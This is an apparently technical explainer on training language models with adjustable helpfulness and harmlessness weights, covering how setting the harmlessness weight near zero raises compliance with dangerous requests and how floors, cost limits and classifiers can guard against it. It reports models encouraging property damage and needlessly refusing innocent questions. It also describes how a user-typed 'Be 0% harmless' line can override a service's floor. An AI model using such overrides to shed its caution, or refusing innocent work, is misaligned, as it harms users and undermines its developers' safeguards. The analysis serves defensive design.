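Even with fixed rewards, the effect of a weight can depend on the training data. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on helpfulness and correctness, once with examples of up to 512 tokens and once with examples of up to 2,048. With a weight of 0.4 on correctness, the model trained with the 512-token limit scored slightly below its reference on both qualities, while the one trained with the 2,048-token limit scored above its reference on both.

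### Zero ignores harm

When w is 0, Δharm disappears from the formula. The model then treats two requests with the same helpfulness lead the same way, even if complying with one would cause minor embarrassment and complying with the other would get people killed. It gives the harmful answer when the helpfulness reward favours it, but the formula doesn't reward harm itself, so the model has no incentive to add harm to a harmless answer.

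A plain weighted sum leaves harmlessness out of the objective when its weight w is zero, but Rewards-in-Context and MOC treat the weights as targets and can push towards harm at w = 0. Some methods also accept negative weights, and Shi and colleagues confirmed that a negative harmlessness weight rewards harm.

Ignoring harmlessness can increase harm, because the helpfulness reward can favour harm indirectly. The two-response example treats all compliance as one answer, but a real model can comply vaguely or in detail. Suppose 90% of the reference model's compliant answers are vague and score 1 higher than refusing on helpfulness, while 10% are detailed and score 2 higher. At w = 0 and β = 0.1, detailed answers outnumber vague ones by about 2,400 to 1. So harm can keep growing after the model complies nearly 100% of the time, because its compliant answers become more useful to someone with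 bad intentions.

A small positive weight can restore the distinction between minor and severe harm if the harmlessness scores reflect it. Suppose two requests both have Δhelp = 1, but Δharm is 0.5 for the first and 20 for the second. At w = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the model complies with the first 99.9% of the time and the second 6% of the time.

But reward models trained on pairs of answers may not produce a lead as large as 20. The Bradley–Terry formula already predicts that more than 99% of people will agree at a lead of 5, so widening it to 20 hardly improves the fit. If the lead in the severe case stops at 5, the model at w = 0.05 also complies with that request 99% of the time. The severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF could help if the developer trains the reward model to use them.

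### Refusals that survive

The reference model's caution stays in the formula at every w. At w = 0 the trained model's odds of complying are the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δhelp/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With Δhelp = 1, the results are:

| Reference model complies | Complies at w = 0, β = 0.5 | Complies at w = 0, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | over 99.9% |
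| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |

At β = 0.5, if the reference model complies 1% of the time, the resulting model still refuses most of the time when the harmlessness weight is zero. At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to comply less than once in two million times to keep the resulting model's compliance under 1%.

Actual training may leave a model more cautious than in the ideal case. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training, and a run of 30,000 prompts would probably never sample an answer with a probability of one in two million. The model could therefore keep refusing requests where compliance is that rare, even at β = 0.1. But the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so learning to comply with one dangerous request can weaken refusals of another, which makes rarity alone an unreliable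 safeguard.

The chance of a compliant answer also depends on how the service picks its answers. In the first example, at β = 0.5 and w = 0, the model gives compliance a 45% probability, so a system that always gives the more likely response would refuse. If the system samples instead, a user who asks five times has a 95% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Even at w = 0.5, that chance is 18%. A developer who tests only the most likely answer to each prompt and then deploys with sampling will underestimate both chances.

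When a model reads its weights as text, the reference model may read them too. Lee and colleagues measure the divergence from a reference that receives the same prompt as the model in training, including an instruction such as "Be 0% harmless, 100% helpful". Mathematically, a weight of zero means that harmlessness is disregarded, but in ordinary English "0% harmless" sounds more like a request for harm. If the reference model interprets it that way, its log-odds of complying rise as the harmlessness weight w falls, and staying close to the reference no longer preserves the model's original caution.

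The effect was probably small in the experiments. Changing the weights in the prompt hardly changed the untrained reference model's answers, while the answers of a model trained on a different pair of qualities covered four to five times the range. A stronger reference model that follows instructions well could respond more. The developer can check by comparing the reference model's answers to dangerous prompts with and without the zero-weight instruction.

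### Which answer the helpfulness reward prefers

So far the helpfulness reward has been higher for complying than for refusing. If it is higher for refusing, lowering w does much less damage. With Δhelp = −0.5, the same reference model and β = 0.1, compliance at w = 0 is 0.1%, compared with 10% for the reference model, so a user who sets w to zero gets a more cautious model than the one the developer started from.

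The sign of Δhelp depends on what the helpfulness labels measured. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF label helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so a dangerous but thorough answer can rank higher on helpfulness. Labellers who simply pick the better answer might rank it lower.

The available measurements suggest that the usual rewards favour complying over refusing. The scores from the two reward models that Lee and colleagues used had a rank correlation of −0.66 on BeaverTails and −0.65 on the 2022 helpful-and-harmless prompts, though rewards for needless refusals may have contributed to the second figure. Similarly, Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only reward models seldom scored a refusal higher when refusing was right.

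Before training anything, a developer can estimate how much safety will be lost at low harmlessness weights. The developer uses the helpfulness reward model to score a compliant answer and a refusal for each of a set of dangerous prompts. The share of prompts on which the compliant answer scores higher is a first estimate of the loss.

### Weak Pareto optimality

Weak Pareto optimality is a looser standard than being on the Pareto front. It requires only that no other model is better on every quality, so a weakly optimal model can still be worse than another model on one quality and no better on the others.

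Lee and colleagues point out that maximising a weighted sum guarantees full Pareto optimality only when all the weights are positive. Suppose two answers score 4 for helpfulness, but one scores −2 for harmlessness and the other, which adds a warning, scores 1. If the harmlessness weight w is positive, the answer with the warning has the higher weighted sum. At w = 0 the sums are equal, so a model that always leaves the warning out still achieves the maximum. That model is weakly Pareto optimal, because no model is more helpful, but adding the warning would make it safer without making it less helpful.

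With an anchor to the reference model, the trained model at w = 0 gives the two tied answers in the same proportion as the reference did. If the reference included the warning in 30% of such answers, the trained model does too. A tiny positive weight restores Pareto optimality in theory but changes the proportion little in practice. At β = 0.1, the share of answers with a warning rises from 30% to 37% at w = 0.01 and to 90% at w = 0.1.

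Lee and colleagues print MAESTRO's answers to the question about hunting for fun, and they fit this account. At w = 0 the model listed game from ducks and rabbits to elk and bear, and called hunting exciting. At w = 0.5 it gave a similar list, then advised the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. At w = 1 it said only that it couldn't answer.

Hunting is legal in many places, so the answer at w = 0 is hardly dangerous, as one would expect when harm is ignored rather than rewarded. The legal caveat makes the answer barely less useful to a hunter. If the helpfulness reward model scored the two lists alike, the model at w = 0 could have given the safer list without lowering its helpfulness score.

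The refusal at w = 1 shows the same effect with the two objectives reversed. A refusal that also suggested a hunter-safety course might have been just as harmless and more useful, but training does not favor it when the weight on helpfulness is zero.

### A measured front on PKU-SafeRLHF

The front that Tsoi and Dönmez measured gives the most detail about the low end. They used MODPO with Alpaca-7B as the reference, β = 0.1, and 9,000 training pairs from a 10,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They generated the most likely answer to each of 700 test prompts, some of them adversarial, and scored it with two public reward models. One gives a reward for helpfulness and the other a cost for harm, where lower is better. The last two columns below give each model's position between the two ends of the slider.

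| Harmlessness weight w | Average reward | Average cost | Share of the total gain in reward | Share of the total rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.24 | −2.37 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | 2.53 | 19% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 2.10 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 32% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 53% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 4.47 | 9.86 | 63% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 54% | 83% |
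| 0.2 | 5.80 | 11.76 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 65% | 92% |
| 0 | 8.48 | 13.20 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the increase in harm occurs well before w reaches zero, with two thirds of the rise in cost occurring by w = 0.5 and nine tenths by w = 0.2. The curve is smoother than in the two-response example, probably because each prompt switches at a different value of w and the curve averages over them.

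Builders also shouldn't expect equal steps on a slider to have equal effects. Lowering the harmlessness weight from 0.1 to 0 raises the reward by 3.73, more than a third of its whole range, and the cost by 1.23. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights generally produce very unevenly spaced points on a Pareto front.

Every intermediate model except the one at w = 0.8 does worse than randomly splitting prompts between the w = 0 and w = 1 models. At w = 0.2, for example, a user gets 75% of the extra helpfulness with 91% of the extra harm. Sending a random 75% of prompts to the w = 0 model and the rest to the w = 1 model would give the same average helpfulness reward with only 75% of the extra harm.

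The model trained at 0.1 is worse than the one trained at 0.2 on both measures, and the same is true of 0.3 compared with 0.4. Each weight had only one training run, so chance could account for these reversals.

The absolute scores may not carry over to other judges, because the reward and cost models were trained on the same family of datasets as the models under test. In the team's experiments on a different dataset, the most likely answers were often long and repetitive, and discouraging repetition raised the scores substantially. The safety tests did not discourage repetition.

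### Filling in the weights between trained models

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two shortcuts for serving a weight that has no MODPO model of its own, and compared each with a model trained directly at that weight. One picks the closest trained model. The other averages the adapters of the two neighbouring models, as in a soup. They tried the first with six models, spaced 0.2 apart, and with three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. For a user who asks for w = 0.1, the results were:

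| How the system serves w = 0.1 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained at 0.1 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| Closest of six models (trained at 0.2) | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| Closest of three models (trained at 0) | 8.48 | 13.20 |
| Average of the models trained at 0 and 0.2 | 6.81 | 12.42 |

At w = 0.1, the merged model differed from the directly trained one by 2.06 points of reward and 0.45 points of cost. At w = 0.5, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.15. Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging couldn't reproduce the directly trained model at 0.1, which scored outside that range. The large gap therefore reflects that model's odd result as much as it reflects merging. Every merged weight was exactly halfway between its neighbours, and other positions remain untested.

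Averaged over requested weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, merging missed by 1.11 points of reward and 1.18 of cost. Picking the closest of six models missed by 1.06 and 2.32, and picking the closest of three missed by 2.01 and 2.79. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither shortcut reliably reproduces direct training, and they advise training a model at the exact weight when its behaviour matters.

Rounding the requested harmlessness weight w to the closest model can remove harmlessness without anyone asking for that. With three models, every request below 0.25 goes to the model trained with no weight on harmlessness, and with six, every request below 0.1 does. A user who chose 0.2 to keep some protection would get none from the three-model service. The developer can avoid this by rounding w up instead of to the nearest value.

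### Protecting the quality with the small weight

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes a training method, RACO, that tries to keep a low-weight quality from collapsing. RACO uses no separate reward models. It computes one DPO loss from the helpfulness labels and another from the harmlessness labels, and each loss has a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. The simple approach, DPO loss weighting, steps against the weighted average

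g₀ = (1 − w) · g_helpful + w · g_harmless

When the two gradients conflict and the harmlessness weight w is small, a step along their weighted mix improves helpfulness and makes harmlessness worse. Conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 technique, corrects the step with a second mix of the gradients, chosen to protect whichever quality the step would serve worst. RACO caps each quality's share of that second mix at the user's weight for that quality. Without the cap, the correction could favour a quality far more than the user asked.

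The cap also means that the protection weakens as w falls. At w = 0.2, the coefficient on harmlessness in the correction is at most 0.2. At w = 0 it is zero, and the update is just the helpfulness gradient scaled up somewhat.

A small example in the paper shows the size of the effect. It has two prompts, two qualities whose labels always disagree, and a weight of 0.05 on the first quality, which can stand for harmlessness. Lower losses are better. The last row, calculated from the weighted loss, gives the result training would reach if it ran long enough.

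| | Loss on the quality with weight 0.05 | Loss on the quality with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Loss weighting, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the cap, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Minimum of the weighted loss | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

After 100 steps, RACO has harmed the low-weight quality less than plain loss weighting has. But the method's convergence proof shows that it settles only where the weighted loss is flat, which in this example is only at the minimum, so RACO is approaching the same minimum more slowly. In a real network the loss is flat in many places, so the path can affect where training ends, and real training also stops early. Still, the example gives no reason to think that RACO changes the optimum for a weight of 0.05.

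In the paper's case studies, a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with w = 0.8 flatly refused to write a sexually explicit scene between two adults. The version trained with w = 0.5 also refused, but offered to write a romantic scene without explicit content. Asked an innocent question about accidentally kicking a classmate, both versions gave the same basic advice to apologise and listen, and differed mostly in tone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the reference model, had already had safety training before these runs, so both refusals may be due more to that training than to w.

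At w = 0.2, the models' answers differed by training method. When asked for crude slang about adult films, the versions of Gemma 3 trained with loss weighting and with AMoPO, a 2025 method that also uses no reward models, listed terms with warnings. The RACO version declined to list any and described how critics write about the genre. When a user said they planned to damage someone's property, the AMoPO version encouraged it, the loss-weighting version gave a muddled warning, and the RACO version told the user not to do it. GPT-5.1, judging with priority on harmlessness, preferred RACO's answers to each alternative's on all four models tested, in 53% to 77% of comparisons.

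The printed answers are single examples chosen to illustrate the method, but the win rates show the same pattern. Three models trained from the same starting model at the same weight can differ in whether they encourage a crime. The team released its code but, to prevent misuse, published only the trained models that had passed its safety tests.

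## Setting a floor under the harmlessness weight

The plainest protection against a harmlessness weight near zero is to stop the system from using one. A floor is a lowest harmlessness weight, here called m, that the system applies whatever the user asks for. A service can impose it on the requested weight w in two ways:

- cutting: w′ = max(w, m)
- rescaling: w′ = m + (1 − m) · w

With m = 0.3, a user who asks for 0.05 gets 0.30 under cutting and 0.335 under rescaling. A user who asks for 0.5 keeps 0.5 under cutting but gets 0.65 under rescaling. The table shows the effect in the earlier two-response example, where the reference model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, complying scores 1 higher on helpfulness, refusing scores 2 higher on harmlessness, and β = 0.1.

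| User asks for | Complies, no floor | Weight after cutting | Complies | Weight after rescaling | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 0.30 | 23% | 0.30 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.30 | 23% | 0.335 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.30 | 23% | 0.44 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.65 | under 0.1% |

Cutting makes the bottom 30% of the slider do nothing, which users may take for a fault unless the slider starts at 0.3. Rescaling keeps the whole slider working but raises the harmlessness weight for everyone except users who choose w = 1. This can make the model refuse more innocent questions that sound alarming. Suppose answering such a question scores 1 higher than refusing on helpfulness, the harmlessness reward model wrongly scores refusing 1 higher than answering, and the reference model answers 95% of the time. At w = 0.5 the two differences cancel, so the model refuses 5%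 of the time. Rescaling raises that weight to 0.65, and the model then refuses 51% of the time, although the user asked for nothing risky.

With more than two qualities, the service also has to decide how much to reduce each of the others when it raises harmlessness to the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.30 and a user sets harmlessness to 0.05, helpfulness to 0.75 and humour to 0.20. Raising harmlessness to 0.30 leaves 0.70 for the other two, which together had 0.95. Multiplying each by 0.70/0.95 gives about 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.15 for humour, and keeps helpfulness weighted 3.75 times as heavily as humour. If the code instead raises harmlessness to 0.30 and then divides all three weights by their new total of 1.25, harmlessness ends up at 0.24, below the floor.

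### What a fixed weight leaves open

A floor on the harmlessness weight does not guarantee a minimum level of harmless behaviour. In the example, the model still complies 23% of the time at m = 0.3, so a user who samples five answers has a 73% chance of getting at least one that complies. With the same floor, the model complies more than 99% of the time on a prompt where complying scores 2 higher on helpfulness and refusing scores 2 higher on harmlessness.

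Rearranging the log-odds formula gives the weight that would hold a prompt to a chosen limit:

w = (Δhelp + β(T − L)) / (Δhelp + Δharm)

L is the reference model's log-odds of refusing, 2.2 in the example, and T is the log-odds of refusing that the operator wants, 4.6 for 99%. The first prompt needs a weight of 0.41, the second needs 0.56, and a prompt with leads of 3 and 1 needs 0.81. An operator can run this calculation over a set of dangerous prompts and choose m to cover, say, 95% of them. However, the model refuses the alarming but innocent question 15% of the time at a weight of 0.56 and 96% of the time at 0.81.

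On the front that Tsoi and Dönmez measured, a floor of 0.3 would have prevented only the last 17% of the rise in harm.

### Leaving the low weights out of training

A careless change to the serving code can remove a floor, so a developer may prefer a model that was never trained on low weights. For a conditioned model, the developer would draw training weights only between m and 1. Lee and colleagues instead use a training distribution that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. They could add a floor by rescaling each sampled weight before writing it into the prompt.

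This guarantee is weak, so the service still has to check w. Although training never rewarded the model for ignoring harmlessness, the model may extrapolate if a user gets "0% harmless" into the prompt. Lee and colleagues' model could act on weights for a pair of qualities it had never trained on, so it had learned something general about reading stated weights. In Panacea, the parameters move along a straight line as w changes, and w = 0 lies on that line, past the last trained point.

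The same idea applies to merged models. A plain soup needs an expert trained on helpfulness alone, and that expert can be much less safe than the model it started from. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on a helpfulness reward only, and the share of harmless answers on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts fell from 69.24% to 38.88%. Bone Soup trains every expert on a skewed mix of rewards, so it never builds such an expert. If the most helpful mix gives harmlessness a share of 0.3, every expert on the server was trained with at least that share, and a bug that loads the wrong one can't take a user below it.

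This protection holds only while the merging code rejects negative shares, because anyone with both experts can use negative shares to extrapolate to a harmlessness weight below 0.3. If they mix the experts' probabilities instead of their parameters, and the experts are ideal, the result is exactly the model for that lower weight.

### Limiting the average cost

A developer can also set the amount of harm allowed and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the harmlessness reward with a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The model is trained on comparisons between answers and on labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels give the score a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. An answer with a cost of 0 is on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of 2 means a predicted 88% chance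 that a worker would label the answer unsafe.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the rule they wanted, that every answer to every prompt should cost at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they relaxed it to a limit on the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the problem in compact form:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Training handles the limit by maximising reward − λ · (cost − d), with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The multiplier λ is a price on harm, and it changes as training goes on:

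ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

In the third of three training rounds, λ started at 1, with α = 0.04 and d = −3. If the average cost were 2, it would exceed the limit by 5, so ln λ would rise by 0.2 and λ would become 1.22. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to 0.92 and training would give more weight to helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues divide the whole expression by 1 + λ, which makes the link to the slider direct. The harmlessness weight is

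w = λ / (1 + λ)

so λ = 1 means w = 0.5, and λ = 1.22 means w = 0.55. (They also split the anchor penalty equally between reward and cost before dividing, so their listed β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 on the weighted sum.)

Suppose that in the running example a refusal costs −1 and compliance costs +1. A limit of d = −0.9 then lets the model comply 5% of the time, which requires w = 0.36, or λ = 0.56. Training at a fixed w of 0.36 would give the same ideal model, so limiting the average cost is a way to find the right weight. The developer can use that weight as m on an existing slider, provided the reward models, their scales and β stay the same. With several qualities, the required weight also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight, so each setting needs its own λ.

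The method reduced the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds, with new adversarial prompts added from the second round on. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues compared the first round with seven fixed weightings, which subtracted between 0.01 and 100 times the cost from the reward (w from 0.01 to 0.99). The extreme weightings sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and GPT-4 judged even the middle settings, w = 0.5 and 0.67, worse than the adjusted multiplier. The comparison isn't wholly clean, because they don't divide the fixed sum, as written, by its total weight. A larger multiplier therefore also weakens the anchor.

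### Safe on average

Average harmfulness can stay within the limit while single answers exceed it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation: very cautious answers to some prompts offset a harmful answer to another. In their example, the answers to two prompts have harmfulness scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

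Li and colleagues ran into the problem when they applied Safe RLHF to their Mistral-7B model. Before training, the model's average cost was already −1.78, although only 69.24% of its answers were harmless. After training, its helpfulness score had doubled, but the harmless share had fallen slightly to 68.35%. They suspect that λ dropped quickly because the model was already close to meeting the limit. A developer who starts from a partly safe model therefore needs a d stricter than zero, or a different kind of limit.

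Peng and colleagues changed the limit. Their method, RePO, penalises max(cost, 0), so a very safe answer earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example the penalised costs are 0 and 5, and λ rises. It never falls again, though they cap it to keep training stable. All of the models below started from Alpaca-7B:

| Model | Average cost | Answers costing 0 or less | Answers GPT-4 judged safe | Change in helpfulness reward |
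|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | none |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |

Safe RLHF's answers had an average cost far below zero, yet more than 9% of them were unsafe. RePO barely changed the average but cut the unsafe share by more than half. It didn't reach its stated goal of no unsafe answers. The cost model used to score the third column had also guided training. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts and found many more unsafe ones from every model.

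Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces that limit with one that holds with high probability. This protects against bad luck in training, but safe answers to some prompts can still offset harmful answers to others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and proposes its own method, LARA, which keeps the chat model frozen and trades reward against cost while the model writes.

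### Worst-case weights during decoding

Another approach takes the choice of weights away from the user altogether. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose the weights afresh for every stretch of text, always against the quality that is doing worst. They first train a value function for each quality, which predicts the final score of an unfinished answer if the reference model completes it. Then the system repeats four steps:

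1. Sample several candidate continuations from the frozen reference model.
2. Score each candidate with every value function.
3. Starting from equal weights, search for the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted sum under those weights.

The filing-cabinet question shows the idea if we ignore the anchor. The least favourable weight for its three answers is w = 0.67, where the refusal and the key-number answer tie at 1.67 and the dangerous answer, the lock-picking instructions, scores 0, so it loses without anyone having to set a floor. Son and colleagues report that their method earns higher worst-case rewards than competing methods on tasks with up to 10 qualities.

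The guarantee covers only the choice among sampled candidates, so if all of them are harmful, the method returns a harmful one. The method also compares scores from different reward models directly, even though the zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score makes helpfulness the lowest score for all three answers. The worst-case weight on harmlessness then drops to zero, and the system gives the lock-picking instructions. A builder has to decide which scores on the two scales count as equally bad before relying on the method for safety.

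During generation, *MATO* tracks the reward each quality has accumulated and shifts weight towards the neglected ones, while keeping the weights near those the user chose. The higher the parameter τ, the closer they stay to the user's choice. An operator who wants to use this kind of correction as a floor should test it with a harmlessness weight of zero, because a rule that only multiplies the user's weight would leave it at zero.

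### Letting weights apply only to harmless requests

All of the floors so far apply equally to a question about yogurt and a question about explosives. A service could instead run a classifier on each request, apply the user's weights when the request looks harmless, and use a fixed weight otherwise. If the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the user's weights will apply to it.

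Suppose the classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, the fixed weight is 0.6, and the user has set w = 0. In the running example, the model almost never complies with a flagged request and almost always complies with a missed one, so it complies with about 5% overall. A floor of 0.3 alone gives 23%, and using both gives 1.2%. On the harder prompt with two leads of 2, the floor alone gives over 99%, and adding it to the classifier leaves compliance at about 5%. These figures assume that users don't look for wordings the classifier misses, and some will. A classifier that reads only the latest message will also miss a dangerous request spread over several turns.

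Dangerous requests are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can flag more innocent requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 50 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, and the classifier catches about 48 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags about 199 innocent requests. At a weight of 0.6, the model refuses 28% of innocent questions that trigger the harmlessness reward model. That rate is high, but it affects only flagged requests, whereas a floor of 0.6 would affect every request.

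RePO does something similar during training, but it sorts answers instead of requests. Peng and colleagues divide each training batch by cost, then train the model on helpfulness alone for safe answers and on the balance of reward and cost for unsafe ones. A developer could let users set the weights for the safe answers but not change the penalty on the unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues call for checks before and after generation in addition to their cost limit.

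### Where the floor has to sit

The service must apply the floor after the last point where the user can change the weight and before the weight reaches the model. For a model soup, that is just before the service merges the models. The right place is harder to identify in a conditioned model that reads its weights as text, because the weights and the question are part of the same input.

Lee and colleagues' model takes w only from the opening of the prompt, so whoever writes the opening sets the weight. A service that lets callers write the whole prompt has no floor. If the service writes the opening itself and puts at least 30% on harmlessness, a user can still type "Be 0% harmless, 100% helpful" in the question. Nothing in plain text marks the service's instruction as the official one, and the model was trained to follow sentences of exactly that form.

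Lee and colleagues mention that some conditioned models receive the weights as special tokens instead. These tokens are safer if the service never produces them from text a user types. A user can still ask in ordinary words for less caution, so the developer should also train on prompts where the question contradicts the official weights and reward the model for following the weights.

### Can better training make a floor cheaper?

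Any floor reduces helpfulness less if the model can give answers that are both safe and useful. Two 2026 papers report that training can produce more of these answers.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, blame the training prompts for this ceiling. When they sampled answers to purely dangerous prompts, more than 30% got the lowest possible helpfulness score, and raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 didn't help. A model trained on such prompts can learn to give a stock refusal. Their method, MORA, finds these prompts and uses a language model to combine each with a harmless request, so that a good answer must decline one part and help with the other. It keeps the combined prompts that get both acceptable and unacceptable answers from the model, and trains on the contrast with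 DPO. They replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples.

| Llama 3, trained on safety and helpfulness data together | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Soup of DPO experts | 60.38% | 67.32% |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

MORA scores 10 points higher than MO-ODPO on helpfulness with no loss of safety. The evaluation measures harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model can do well on both by refusing the first set and answering the second, so the scores are more a sign that MORA separates the two kinds of request better than that it resolves the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness within a dangerous request. The main results include no test on harmless questions that sound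 dangerous, which would reveal needless refusals. MORA also does not take user weights, so the table shows only one trade-off per method.

Better answers make a moderate floor far more effective but don't remove the need for one. In the running example, a third response could decline the dangerous part and help with the rest, scoring 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.9 for harmlessness. Full compliance scores 1 and 0, and refusal scores 0 and 2. Even if the reference model gives the new response only 5% of the time, at the expense of refusals, adding it lowers full compliance at a floor of 0.3 from 23% to 2.4%, and the model gives the new response 90% of the time. At w = 0, the model still complies fully 94% of the time, because harmlessness no longer counts and the new response is slightly less helpful.

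Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, blame the training process instead. They argue that training on a weighted sum gets stuck at conservative compromises because it blocks any step that hurts one quality, even when that step would lead to a better result on all of them. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), temporarily gives less weight to a token's harm to one quality when the others gain enough from it. On Llama 3.1 8B with equal weights, an AI judge gave PLC 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for Li and colleagues' method and 4.03 and 8.33 for rewarded soups. On BeaverTails, PLC's hypervolume was about 31.7% higher than Rewards-in-Context's.

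The reward model scores on the same test are less favorable to PLC. It scored 0.18 on the harmlessness reward, while the best model trained on a single reward scored 1.12, so PLC still gave up some harmlessness for its helpfulness.

The leniency also weakens a floor. The parameter τ controls how sharply leniency switches on. At τ = 0.05, one of the better settings in Tan and colleagues' tests, if a token improves the expected helpfulness score by 0.1 and lowers the expected harmlessness score, PLC cuts the harmlessness penalty to 24% of its size. A floor of 0.3 then acts like 0.07 for that step. With two qualities, the size of the cut doesn't depend on the user's weights. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training converges, but acknowledge that it might stay active for a long time in noisy training. They tested harmlessness weights only from 0.1 to 0.9.

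P-GAPO, Li and colleagues' version with user weights, rescales the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients to the same length before weighting them. In most cases it beat ordinary weighted-sum training at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

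## Leaving harmlessness out of the controls users see

A floor lets users lower the harmlessness weight only to a set limit. Designers can instead make harmlessness a hidden dimension, a quality that is trained into the system but that users cannot adjust. They choose its weight themselves and offer settings only for other qualities.

### Research systems without a harmlessness control

Personalized soups, which merge expert models on request, let users choose expertise, informativeness and style. Directional preference alignment, which writes the user's weights into the prompt, lets users set helpfulness and verbosity. Neither team cites safety as its reason for leaving harmlessness out.

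Jang and colleagues wanted to serve people whose tastes conflict. Some prefer concise, unpretentious answers and others prefer informative, polite ones, and a single general reward can't satisfy both. Wang and colleagues chose verbosity because people and AI judges sometimes favour a longer answer that is no better. They cite one study that found 77% of ChatGPT's answers verbose, and another in which average length grew 2.5 times over repeated rounds of DPO. They name harmlessness among the qualities an assistant needs, but their helpfulness score averaged ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so no part of the reward directly measured harm.

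Neither team trained for harmlessness, so strictly speaking it isn't a hidden dimension in either system. Any caution the models had predated this training, and no reward helped preserve it. A builder who copies these controls still has to add a harmlessness reward.

### What deployed products let people change

As of December 2026, ChatGPT users can choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI introduced these settings in December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can also pick a personality, such as Professional, Quirky or Cynical, which OpenAI says doesn't change the safety rules ChatGPT follows. OpenAI also says that choosing Less for warmth or enthusiasm keeps answers just as long and complete, but it illustrates this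 with sample answers and gives no measurements.

Google gives developers more control over safety. The Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Each has four positions, from Off to "Block most". Google suggests that a developer writing video game dialogue might allow more content rated dangerous. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Developers can't disable other protections, against harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

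Turning off one of these filters has a much smaller effect than setting w to zero, even though the filters look like harmlessness sliders. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that filters block harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. In the running example with β = 0.1, a model trained at w = 0.5 complies with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time. If the developer turns off its filter, the user sees those rare answers, but the model still complies only 0.1% of the time. A model at w = 0 complies more than 99.9% of the time.

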